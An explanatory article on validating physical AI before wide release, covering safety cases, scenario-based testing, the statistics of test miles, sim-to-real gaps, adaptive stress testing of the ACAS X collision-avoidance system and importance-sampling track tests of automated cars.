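# Testing Physical AI Before Full Exposure: Adversarial Scenarios, Simulation and Staged Deployment

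## What has to be shown, and why test miles alone cannot show it

Physical AI is artificial intelligence that senses the world and acts on it through a machine. In a driverless taxi, for example, software reads the cameras and radar and controls the steering and brakes. Other examples are a robot hand that adjusts its grip to the force at its fingertips and a trained neural network that chooses a fighter aircraft's manoeuvres. The software's output is movement, often near people.

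A chatbot's mistake is text, which somebody can usually check or ignore before it has any effect. When a car brakes a second too late and hits someone, no later correction can undo the injury. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) analyses the hazards of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that uses radar and a camera to detect pedestrians and brakes when the car is about to hit one. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the likely result is a death, though the driver can still brake. If it brakes hard for a "ghost", such as a traffic cone it has classified as a person, the driver has no chance to counteract it, and the braking can also kill. A driverless car has nobody on board to correct either error.

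Developers have to show that a system is safe enough before large numbers of people are exposed to it. Driving test miles and counting accidents cannot show this in a reasonable time, because road deaths are too rare. Developers therefore also search a simulator for situations in which the system fails, and release the system in stages.

### What "safe enough" refers to

A safety claim always comes with conditions. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions (places, speeds, weather, hours) its developers designed it for. SMIRK's domain is deliberately small and covers only simulated rural roads. Evidence from those roads does not show how the brake would perform in a city.

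Exposure is the amount of operation in which a failure could do harm, measured in miles, flight hours or people nearby. Car engineers also use the word more narrowly, to mean how often a hazardous situation arises. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, rates each hazardous situation by its exposure in this sense, how badly it could hurt someone and how well the people involved could still control it (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018, *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*).

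Residual risk is the risk that remains after all testing and mitigation. It is never zero, and the procedure in a companion standard, ISO 21448, is built on that fact. The standard covers systems that cause harm while working as designed, because their perception or judgement is too weak for the situation. As Borg and colleagues summarize the procedure, engineers first test the system in known hazardous scenarios. They then search for unknown ones and estimate how likely the system is to encounter any that remain undiscovered. If the remaining risk is small enough, they record it as acceptable. Otherwise, they change the system and repeat the process.

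A safety case pulls all this together in a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Even for SMIRK's single learned component, it includes 34 items of evidence. One requirement allows the component to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. This is tolerable because the camera delivers ten images a second, so one missed image matters much less than a run of them, and a separate requirement limits runs: in 99% of sequences of five images, the component may miss a pedestrian in at most one image. An accuracy figure alone would not have shown this. The safety case is complete but covers only a simulated car, and SMIRK's developers warn that nobody should ever put the system in a real vehicle.

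### One crossing child, described three ways

Testers need descriptions of situations that are precise enough to run as tests. A scenario describes how a scene develops over time, including the road, the other actors and what they do. Menzel and colleagues distinguish three levels of detail for scenarios, and a test from Euro NCAP, the European body that publishes safety ratings for new cars, illustrates all three.

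A functional scenario is a description in words that experts can discuss when looking for hazards. For example, Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2025) describes a car travelling forwards while a child runs into its path from behind an obstruction on the near side of the road.

A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each one a range. In the current version of Euro NCAP's protocol, *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026), the car travels at 10 to 60 km/h and the child at 5 km/h, by day or by night. If the car didn't brake, its front would hit the child at 25, 50 or 75% of the car's width. Engineers can also attach probabilities to the ranges to record how often each value occurs in real traffic.

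A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter: the car travels at 40 km/h, the child moves at 5 km/h, they meet at the middle of the bonnet, and it is night. Only a concrete scenario can be run on a track or in a simulator. According to *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020), it becomes a test case once it has criteria for passing and failing.

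Euro NCAP varies the car's speed in steps of ten, so its version of the child's crossing has 36 combinations (six speeds, three meeting points, day and night). The number is manageable only because the protocol leaves out most real-world variation. If speed varies continuously and the tests also cover the child's height, rain, a low sun and the gap between the parked cars, the number of concrete scenarios is unlimited. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) likewise notes that pedestrian crossings have infinitely many instances, which makes it hard to demonstrate safety in all of them. Testers can choose cases systematically by sampling the boundaries and typical values of each range, but Menzel and colleagues point out that this gives them no method for deciding when coverage is sufficient.

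### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a car has a fixed probability *p* of causing a death in any one mile, and that what happens in one mile does not affect the next. The probability that it drives *n* miles without a death is then

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which a record this clean would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For a very small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So

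*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* miles without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 per *n* miles. A car with a higher rate would drive that far without a failure less than one time in twenty.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to American roads. Its benchmark was the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles that must be driven without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015 and killed nobody. By the same formula, the upper limit on their death rate was about 230 per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate.

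The figure of 275 million miles is the best case, because it assumes a perfect record and is only enough to show that the car is no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed to answer two harder questions, and they covered injuries and crashes as well as deaths.

| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
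|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, after a record with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers' (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A single death during the test would raise the first figure from 275 million to about 435 million miles. The 8.8 billion miles in the second row would involve about 96 deaths, the number needed to estimate the rate to within 20%, so driving them is not a realistic test to complete before release.

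The mileages in the columns for injuries and crashes are lower, and they are the best argument for test driving, because a developer can feasibly drive a few million miles. But a low rate of frequent harms does not establish a low rate of rare ones. A vehicle that seldom has minor crashes may still fail badly in a rare situation that kills someone, and its ratio of minor to fatal crashes may not match that of human drivers. A commercial service accumulates miles faster than a test fleet, but it does so with passengers on board, when testing was supposed to come before that exposure.

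The formula also assumes that the test miles resemble the miles the car will later drive, but driving conditions vary, and a record from dry suburban streets puts no limit on the failure rate in snow. The benchmark of 1.09 includes motorcycles, whose death rate is about twenty times the average, and every kind of road, so it suits a car that can drive anywhere better than a taxi confined to one district. The benchmark also changes over time. In 1994 the American rate was 1.73.

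A software change weakens the evidence from test miles even more. The derivation assumes one value of *p* throughout, but a new version of the software has a new value, which nobody has measured. Strictly, the count starts again at zero. RAND's imaginary fleet of 100 cars would cover about 1.8 million miles a month, so a developer who issued a new version every month could never show more than that the death rate was below roughly 165 per 100 million miles, about 150 times the human rate. In practice, developers argue that most of the old miles still count because the change was small. They may be right, but their argument depends on engineering judgement about the change, which is hard to make for a neural network because retraining to fix one behaviour can shift others.

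### Looking for failures and rationing exposure

One response is to search for rare events instead of waiting for them. An adversarial scenario is one that a search has chosen because the system under test (the software or machine whose safety is in question) is likely to fail in it. The adversary is normally just another road user at a bad moment, and ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks. In the child's crossing, a search would run one concrete scenario, measure how close the car came to the child, then adjust the speeds and timing and repeat, moving towards the combinations that leave the smallest margin. Borg and colleagues describe earlier work by Ben Abdessalem and others (2016), who tested the pedestrian detector on which SMIRK is modelled. The 2016 study paired an evolutionary search with approximations of the simulator that took less computation, so it needed few full simulations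 to find critical scenarios.

A collision found in this way proves that a failure exists, at least in the simulator, and engineers can replay it and fix the cause. A search that finds no failure proves much less, because it covers a finite number of points and may miss the region where failures occur. The number of collisions cannot be read as a rate either, because the search favors dangerous cases, which are far less common on the road. Importance sampling, which tests rare events more often than they occur and then reweights the results, can recover a rate if the true frequencies are known. For their own safety evidence, Borg and colleagues preferred a systematic grid of test cases and saw search as a complement for pinpointing weaknesses.

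An unrestricted search for adversarial scenarios will also produce unrealistic ones. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) set every parameter to its worst value at once, with pedestrians sprinting out from behind a parked vehicle, black ice and a very slow reaction. Under those assumptions, a car could pass the parked vehicle safely only at less than 0.01 metres per second. No useful car can pass that test, so failing it gives no information about the car's safety. An adversarial scenario has to be plausible and survivable by a competent driver, and somebody has to decide where those limits lie.

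The other response is to gather the evidence that only real-world operation can provide, while limiting the harm done in the process. In staged deployment, a developer releases the system in steps of increasing exposure or difficulty, and takes each step only if evidence from the previous one supports it. A car might go from a closed track to public roads with a safety driver, and then to a small district without one. Each stage can yield a bound like the one derived above. If the car completes 3.9 million miles in the district without injuring anyone, its injury rate there is below 77 per 100 million miles, with 95% confidence. The bound holds for that software, on those streets and in the weather that occurred. How much of it carries over to the next stage is a separate problem.

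Kalra and Paddock thought pilot studies might be an essential step before widespread use, with developers, insurers, government and consumers sharing the liability. They also warned that even with simulation and pilots added to test driving, it may be impossible to establish a car's safety before release. Still, a search in simulation can produce the case of the child behind the parked cars thousands of times without endangering a child, while a staged deployment on real streets includes situations that nobody thought to simulate.

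### Four kinds of simulation

Simulators differ mainly in what reacts to the system under test.

Log replay feeds the software sensor data recorded on a real drive, and engineers compare the software's decisions with what the driver did. The data are real and the method costs little, but the recorded traffic cannot react to what the software does. Suppose the driver in the recording slowed for the child and a van behind slowed as well. If the new software brakes to a full stop, the van keeps to its recorded path and passes through the car, and any result after that moment is meaningless.

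In closed-loop simulation, the system's actions change what happens next. A physics simulator computes each moment from the last, using equations for the car's motion and models of its sensors, so a car that brakes earlier arrives later. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli et al., 2026) points out that popular platforms, including SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA, typically move the other vehicles by simple rules or along recorded tracks. With recorded tracks, the loop is only partly closed, because the other vehicles do not respond to the test car.

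Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects a real component, such as the car's computer or its brake controller, to a simulated world. This exposes delays and electrical faults that a software-only simulation would miss. Because the component runs in real time, the simulation must too, so the method is better suited to checking selected scenarios than to searching through millions.

A world model is a neural network that generates what the sensors would record next, given the system's actions. It learns from recordings how scenes unfold, so nobody has to write the rules by hand, and the simulated traffic can react in varied ways. But a tester wants to know what would happen after actions that nobody took in the recordings, and the recordings contain very few crashes. *A Taxonomy and Comprehensive Survey of Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a preprint, lists limited or biased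 data and the modelling of rare dangerous events among the open problems.

### Where simulation and the world diverge

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and in the real world. Three of its sources matter most for safety tests.

What a robot senses in simulation can differ from what it senses in reality. In *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of a robot hand that grasps with a set force, the simulator supplied the exact state of the object, but the real hand had to rely on noisy cameras, with errors from calibration and lighting. Borg and colleagues found that generating SMIRK's training data in a simulator limited the validity of the non-pedestrian examples in particular. A simulated roadside contains only objects that somebody has modelled, so the system can always meet real objects that were missing from its training data.

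Simulators also get physics wrong. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of data for training robots, separates errors of geometry, such as a wrong joint limit, from errors of dynamics, such as friction, contact and motor delay. Careful modelling often reduces errors of geometry. Errors of dynamics are harder to remove because current simulators capture these effects only in part and often simplify contact further to save computing time. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) adds that some of the randomness in real motion is difficult or impossible to represent. These errors can change the result of a test. A car travelling at 40 km/h stops in about 7 metres if it brakes at 9 metres per second squared, but needs more than 10 metres if a wet road limits braking to 6. A simulator that assumes dry-road grip could therefore pass a car that would hit a child on a wet road.

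The behaviour of other road users is also hard to reproduce. *Towards an Ontology for Scenario Definition for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes a crossing test in which the pedestrian walks at 1 metre per second however close the car comes. Real pedestrians hesitate, run or step back, partly in response to what the car does. Rule-based driver models have a similar defect. According to Rahmani and colleagues, they reproduce aggregate traffic but have difficulty reproducing the variety among individual drivers, which is where dangerous encounters come from.

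*Physical AI* (2026) observes that closed-loop operation amplifies any gap between simulation and reality: a slightly wrong image leads to a slightly wrong action, which puts the machine in a slightly wrong place, where the next image is worse. It recommends identifying which gap is at fault before changing anything. For physics, that means sending identical commands to the simulator and the real machine and comparing the responses. It also describes a scoring gap, where the simulator counts as a success something that would fail in reality, such as a part pushed to the right depth that would not hold in a real fixture.

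In a safety test, the direction of a simulator's error matters as much as its size. A false collision wastes some of engineers' time, but repeating the test on a track can expose the mistake. When the simulator wrongly reports a pass, nobody has a reason to repeat the test, and engineers may first discover the error on the road.

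## Aircraft collision avoidance: searching for the most likely failure

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry a system that warns pilots about nearby traffic and, if a collision threatens, tells them to climb or descend. Since the 1990s this has been the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Its successor is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). While ACAS X was a prototype, researchers on its validation team developed adaptive stress testing, which searches a simulator for the most likely way a system can fail.

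TCAS and ACAS X both track other aircraft by radio and issue an advisory, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The systems on the two aircraft exchange messages so that they do not send both aircraft up or both down. Neither system flies the aircraft, so a test has to simulate the pilots as well.

### From fixed rules to a computed table

TCAS follows fixed rules to project both aircraft forward in straight lines and, if they will soon pass too close, pick the direction that gives the greater separation, assuming the pilot will respond after five seconds. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) traces the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, partly to the rigidity of these rules. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew obeyed an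 air traffic controller and descended too. Reversing the advice to the second crew would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not allow it. TCAS also alerts too often, and in some situations more than 80% of its alerts come during normal procedures with no risk of collision.

ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of costs, which engineers compute in advance. They divide the possible encounters into as many as 10 million states, each a combination of positions and velocities. They assign a large cost to a near collision and small costs to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. A probabilistic model gives the chance of moving from each state to any other within the next second. The calculation then runs backwards from the moment of potential collision. In each state, the expected cost of an advisory is

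cost of the advisory + average cost of the states that may follow, weighted by their probabilities

The table records the option with the lowest penalty, and the calculation moves back another second. This technique, called dynamic programming, accounts for every possible future without listing them all. The calculation took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, ACAS X estimates the current state once a second and looks up the best action.

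The table accepts some collision risk in exchange for fewer alerts, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an advisory a penalty of 10. If the risk of a near collision is 5% with no advisory and 1% with a climb, the expected penalty is 50 for no advisory and 10 + 10 = 20 for a climb, so ACAS X advises a climb. If the risk with no advisory is only 1.5%, the expected penalty for no advisory falls to 15, and ACAS X gives none, although a climb would be slightly safer. Some risk always remains, because removing it would require alerting pilots constantly.

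The measure of that risk is the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) gives estimates from 1.5 million simulated encounters. With TCAS on both aircraft, a near mid-air collision was 0.8% as likely as with no system. With ACAS X, it was 0.28% as likely.

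A new system that is better on average can still be worse in some situations. In 2012 an early version of ACAS X issued 38% more advisories than TCAS during approaches to parallel runways, because the model used to compute its table did not include such approaches. TCAS was already preventing nearly all near mid-air collisions, so replacing it could introduce failures that TCAS would have avoided. Engineers needed to find these failures, but random simulation rarely produces a failure of either system.

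### Letting an adversary control chance

An ordinary simulation draws its random events from a probability model. In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm chooses those events to make the system fail. The chosen events, called disturbances, can include anything random in the environment, such as sensor noise, a gust of wind or a pilot's response. In the ACAS X experiments, the algorithm controlled only the pilots' turns, climbs and changes of speed when they were not following an advisory.

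The simulated encounter becomes a sequence of decisions, one per second for up to 50 seconds. At each step the algorithm picks a disturbance, the simulator moves both aircraft forward, and ACAS X responds. The algorithm then receives a reward. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define the total for one encounter as

ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ + (*R* if a near mid-air collision occurs, or −*d* if it does not)

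Here *p*₁ is the probability of the first disturbance, *R* is a fixed reward of zero or more, and *d* is the distance between the aircraft at their closest. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the more likely of two paths that end in failure scores higher. The distance term guides the search before it has found any failure. In the original version of the reward, every path without a near mid-air collision scored minus infinity, so a miss of 200 feet scored the same as a miss of two miles, and the search was largely random.

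The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supplied ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state the researchers could not read or set. They instead controlled the simulator's random number generator, which always produces the same output when started from the same number, called a seed. The algorithm chooses a seed for each second of the encounter. To return to an earlier moment, it restarts the encounter and replays the seeds up to that point. Engineers can replay a failure in the same way.

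The algorithm chooses the seeds by Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from computer Go. Each branch of the tree is a seed tried at a given moment, and each run of the simulator has four steps:

1. Starting from the beginning of the encounter, the algorithm follows branches it has already tried. At each fork it picks the one with the highest value of *Q* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*), where *Q* is the average total reward that followed that branch, *N* is the number of visits to the fork and *n* the number of times it took that branch. The second term favours branches it has seldom tried, and the constant *c* sets how strongly.
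2. From time to time it adds a new seed at a fork. The number of seeds is limited to about 0.5 × *N*^0.85, or 25 after 100 visits, so that it revisits promising branches often enough to judge them.
3. When it reaches a point that is not yet in the tree, it adds that point and completes the encounter with random seeds.
4. It uses the resulting reward to update *Q* for every branch it followed.

The two-aircraft search repeated this 2,000 times for each encounter and returned the path with the highest reward.

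### Two failures with different probabilities

This example uses a simplified three-step encounter, with *R* set to zero and invented probabilities. On one path, a pilot begins an ordinary descent at a bad moment and turns slightly towards the other aircraft. On another, a pilot flying level suddenly dives at the other aircraft as they pass. Both paths end in a near mid-air collision. On a third path, nothing unusual happens and the aircraft pass 800 feet apart.

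| Path | Probability of each step | Probability of the path | Sum of logarithms | Distance penalty | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly timed descent | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.01 | −4.6 | 0 | −4.6 |
| Sudden dive | 0.001, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.00081 | −7.1 | 0 | −7.1 |
| Safe passage | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.648 | −0.4 | −800 | −800.4 |

The safe passage is by far the most probable path, but the distance penalty ranks it last. Of the two failures, the search returns the badly timed descent, which is about 12 times as likely as the dive. A search for the smallest separation might have returned the dive instead, because a pilot who aims at another aircraft can get as close as they want.

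The difference matters because each fix has a drawback. ACAS X could protect against sudden dives by alerting whenever two level aircraft are about to pass, but pilots would then receive many more unnecessary alerts. An engineer who saw only the dive might accept those extra alerts to prevent something that almost never happens, and leave the more common failure unfixed.

### What the search found in ACAS X

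Lee and his co-authors ran the search on 100 two-aircraft encounters. They took the starting positions from a statistical model of American airspace, which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had built from radar data, and chose ones likely to lead to trouble. The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the encounters. Random sampling, with the same number of encounters and the same computing time, found none. Because an adversarial search looks for failures, the 18% doesn't estimate how often they occur.

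Many of the failures depended on timing. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude after ACAS X had told one to climb but before its pilot reacted. The pilot then began climbing from below the other aircraft, and ACAS X reversed the advisory too late. In others, a fast turn shortened the time available, or a pilot manoeuvred hard against an advisory before complying. Some involved sudden dives or climbs like the one in the table. Most had several causes.

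A second set of 100 encounters involved three aircraft converging on one point, and the search found a near mid-air collision in 25 of them. Some of these exposed a fault in how the aircraft coordinate. Coordination messages pass between pairs, so an aircraft can receive "do not climb" from one neighbour and "do not descend" from another. Normally it stays level while the others move around it. In these failures, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and ACAS X gave them the same vertical rate, so they closed in on each other without separating vertically. The development team already knew of the problem, and both the ACAS X and TCAS teams were working on it. This was probably the most useful result for an engineer, because the pilots had done nothing strange and a better coordination scheme could remove the fault.

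### Where the new system fails and the old one does not

*Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) extends the method to compare ACAS X with TCAS by running each in its own simulator. Both simulators receive the same seeds, so the pilots behave identically until the two systems give different advice. The reward rises when ACAS X comes close to a near mid-air collision, falls when TCAS does, and again includes the log-probabilities. This steers the algorithm toward likely encounters that only TCAS resolves.

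Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters with a later version of ACAS X and kept the ten best paths from each. They then swapped the two systems and repeated the search.

| Search | Paths kept | Paths with a near mid-air collision | Starting positions they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 27,000 | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 27,000 | 39 | 22 |

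The last column is the fairer comparison, because paths from the same starting position may be variations on one failure. The result agrees with ordinary simulations, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by 17% to 54%, depending on the set of encounters. But the search also showed that this improvement involved trade-offs.

ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which is one reason it alerts less often. Later alerts can be a disadvantage when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. In one case, two aircraft approached each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X issued advisories for both to level off, but they crossed in altitude before they could do so. It then strengthened the same advisories, which now directed the aircraft back toward each other. In the same encounter with TCAS, the system issued no advisory and the aircraft passed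 safely. In another case, TCAS succeeded because it alerted both pilots earlier.

TCAS failed in a different way. Two aircraft approached almost head-on at the same height, and TCAS issued its advice just as they crossed in altitude, so following it brought them closer. TCAS then reversed the advice, but the aircraft crossed a second time before the pilots responded, and nearly collided when they crossed a third time. ACAS X alerted slightly earlier and did not reverse its advice.

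The researchers judged all 28 ACAS X failures to be operationally rare and reported their findings to the development team. The failures did not prevent approval, but they gave designers specific drawbacks of fewer alerts to weigh against the benefit.

### Flight tests and approval

The FAA planned a proof-of-concept flight test for 2013, two years before the first search results appeared. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe a plan in which an FAA aircraft would carry the new decision logic on existing TCAS hardware and fly planned encounters with other FAA aircraft, some with TCAS and some with no collision avoidance. Keeping the old sensors meant that any difference in the results would come from the new logic. The plan included normal passes, which should produce few alerts, and deliberate mistakes. Such flights can confirm that the software works in the air as it does in simulation and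 that crews accept its advice, but they are far too few to measure collision risk.

RTCA, the American body that writes standards for aviation equipment, accepted ACAS X on 20 September 2018 and published the standard on 2 October (RTCA, 2018). Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issued a matching standard the same month. EUROCAE's *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality Change 1* (2019) then revised requirements and tests to correct problems found when manufacturers first built the system.

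The FAA's equipment standard for ACAS X took effect on 28 February 2020, and in March 2022 the FAA stopped accepting new aircraft applications for TCAS. The International Civil Aviation Organization accepted ACAS X as an additional option in 2022. Flight testing has continued with versions for other aircraft. *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* (Rorie and Smith, 2024) describes tests of the helicopter version, which NASA completed in October 2023.

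The approved system does not protect aircraft in every situation. In January 2025, an airliner and a military helicopter collided at low altitude over the Potomac in Washington. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* (2026) reports that in a simulation of the accident, a prototype of ACAS X's helicopter version would have warned the helicopter's crew of traffic 73 seconds before the collision. But neither TCAS nor the airliner version of ACAS X would have issued an advisory to climb or descend, because both suppress such advisories near the ground.

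### What the search could not reach

A search can only find failures that its disturbance model allows. In these experiments the sensors had no noise, and pilots always obeyed, exactly five seconds after a first advisory and three seconds after later ones. The search therefore could not produce a crew that ignored its advisory throughout, as one did at Überlingen. The ACAS X table allowed for a wide range of response times, so in this respect the search was narrower than the design it was testing. This assumption is risky because safety can suffer when pilots depart from the response a system was designed for, as Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*. European validation work used a second pilot model based on observed behaviour, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 11-A1 Contextual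 Note* (2019).

The model also determines which failure counts as most likely. The simulator left out the early traffic warnings that make pilots more careful, so it overstated the probability of sudden manoeuvres. The likelihood of a path excluded the likelihood of its starting position, and in one ACAS X failure it was unclear how the aircraft could have reached that position. If these probabilities are wrong, engineers may work on a less likely failure first.

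Even with a perfect model, the most likely single path to failure may not belong to the most likely kind of failure. Suppose one kind of failure can happen in only one way, with a probability of 0.1%, while another can happen in 5,000 slightly different ways, each with a probability of one in a million. The second kind is five times as likely in total (0.5%), but the search returns the first. Estimating the total probability is a separate task, which Lee and colleagues left for later work.

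In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, the search returned a path without a near mid-air collision. There may have been no reachable collision from that starting position, or 2,000 runs may have been too few to find one. Tree search is certain to find the best path only as the number of runs grows without limit. Formal verification can prove that a failure is impossible by checking every state of a mathematical model. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Von Essen and Giannakopoulou, 2014) applied it to ACAS X to complement the team's simulations. The paper had to analyse a simplified version of the system to keep the calculation manageable, and a proof about that version does not rule out a failure in the software used in flight.

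## A test track in Michigan with virtual dangerous drivers

Adaptive stress testing finds likely ways for a system to fail, but it does not estimate how often the system will fail. Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and their colleagues at the University of Michigan built a test that does. A real automated car drives around an empty track while a computer simulates the traffic around it. At selected moments, one of the virtual drivers does something dangerous, such as cutting in sharply. The real car brakes or swerves in response, but any collision is with a virtual vehicle. Dangerous moves are far more common in this test than on a real road, so the researchers scale the crash count down to estimate the crash rate in ordinary driving.

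In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) worked out the method's statistics and tested them in simulation. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) then added a real car and a neural network to control the virtual drivers.

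### Recovering the ordinary crash rate

Let *x* stand for everything that happens by chance in one test, chiefly what the other vehicles do. In natural traffic, *x* has probability *p*(*x*). Let *A*(*x*) be 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it does not. The crash rate in natural traffic is then

P(crash) = Σ *A*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)

An ordinary test draws *x* from *p* and counts the share of tests that end in a crash. A tester can instead draw *x* from another distribution, *q*, in which dangerous behaviour is more common. Multiplying and dividing each term by *q*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged:

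P(crash) = Σ *A*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × *q*(*x*)

The right-hand side is the average of *A*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over tests drawn from *q*, so each crash has a weight of *p*/*q*. If some behaviour is 1,000 times as common in the test as on the road, a crash that results from it counts as one thousandth of a crash. This method, called importance sampling, gives an unbiased estimate, meaning one that is correct on average, as long as *q* gives some probability to every situation that can cause a crash in natural traffic.

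The gain comes from needing fewer tests. With *n* ordinary tests and a small crash probability *P*, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√(*nP*) of the estimate. For a margin of 30%,

*n* = 1.96² / (0.3² × *P*) ≈ 43/*P*

If the car crashes once in a million tests, the tester needs about 43 million of them, and will see about 43 crashes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that this car crashes in only two situations: when another car cuts in sharply and when the car ahead brakes hard. Each situation occurs in 5 out of every million natural tests, and the car crashes in a tenth of them. Each therefore causes 0.5 crashes per million tests, for a total of one. Under a good *q*, each situation occurs in a quarter of the tests. The car then crashes in 5% of tests, and each crash has a weight of 0.000005/0.25 = 0.00002. The estimate is 0.05 × 0.00002, or one in a million, which matches the natural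 crash rate. Because crashes are now common and all have the same weight, about 800 tests are enough.

Using a badly chosen *q* can be worse than not using one. Suppose the tester overlooks hard braking, so that cut-ins occur in half the tests but hard braking is 100 times rarer than on the road. A crash caused by hard braking then has a weight of 100 and occurs only once in 200 million tests.

| Traffic in the test | Tests with a sharp cut-in | Tests with hard braking | Tests needed for a 30% margin |
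|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 5 in a million | 5 in a million | 43 million |
| Good *q* | 25% | 25% | 800 |
| Bad *q* | 50% | 1 in 20 million | 2.1 billion |

The tester is unlikely to notice the problem. After 1,000 tests with the bad *q*, the car will have crashed about 50 times, always after a cut-in, and the estimate will be 0.5 crashes per million with an apparent margin of 27%. The true rate is 1 per million. The formula is still correct on average, but only because of an enormous correction that almost no tester would run enough tests to see.

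### Why only a few moments change

Researchers had used importance sampling to test automated cars before. Zhao and others applied it to lane changes in 2016, and O'Kelly and others applied rare-event simulation to a complete driving system in 2018. According to Feng and colleagues, existing scenario-based methods, including a 2020 method by Sinha, O'Kelly and others, worked mainly for short stretches of driving with few other vehicles.

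The obstacle is that the weight of a whole test is the product of the ratios of *p* to *q* for every choice by every vehicle, so small differences compound. The average squared weight determines how widely the results scatter. If altering each choice raises that average by 1%, altering 12 choices raises it by 13%, and altering 800 multiplies it by nearly 2,900. Choices that keep their natural probabilities have a ratio of exactly 1 and add nothing to the scatter.

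The 2021 method therefore leaves almost all the traffic alone. Most serious crashes involve few vehicles: in the United States in 2018, about 91.5% of fatal injuries in traffic crashes occurred in crashes with only one or two vehicles. So the program alters the behaviour of at most one vehicle at a time. It repeats four steps for each second of the simulation:

1. For each nearby vehicle, it looks up how often real drivers in that situation choose each of 33 manoeuvres: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 rates of acceleration or braking.
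2. It estimates the probability that each manoeuvre would lead to a crash with the test car. The tester usually can't see inside the car's software, so the program uses standard models of how cars follow one another and change lanes as a stand-in for it.
3. It multiplies the two numbers to get the manoeuvre's "criticality". A manoeuvre scores zero if drivers never make it or if it poses no danger. The vehicle with the highest total becomes the adversary. If every vehicle scores zero, the program changes nothing.
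4. It draws the adversary's manoeuvre from a mixture. With probability *ε*, it uses the natural frequencies. Otherwise, it picks manoeuvres in proportion to their criticality.

The natural share in the last step protects against a bad *q*. Because *q* is never less than *ε* × *p*, the ratio for one altered choice cannot exceed 1/*ε*, which is 2 when *ε* is 0.5. In the invented example, the ratio for hard braking was 100. A poor stand-in for the car's software can still waste tests by making the wrong vehicle the adversary, but it does not bias the result.

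Feng and colleagues tried this on two simulated cars, one that followed fixed rules and one trained by reinforcement learning. The program altered only 1.7% of nearby vehicles' manoeuvres in tests of the first car and 1.5% in tests of the second. The number of tests needed for a 30% margin fell from 44 million to 87,000 for the rule-based car, a factor of about 500, and from 141 million to 23,000 for the trained car, a factor of about 6,000.

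### Training the virtual drivers

The 2021 program used a hand-made formula to set how often the adversary made a dangerous manoeuvre. In the 2023 version, a neural network sets the probability of that manoeuvre every tenth of a second, anywhere from 0.1% to 99.9%. The criticality score still selects the vehicle and the manoeuvre.

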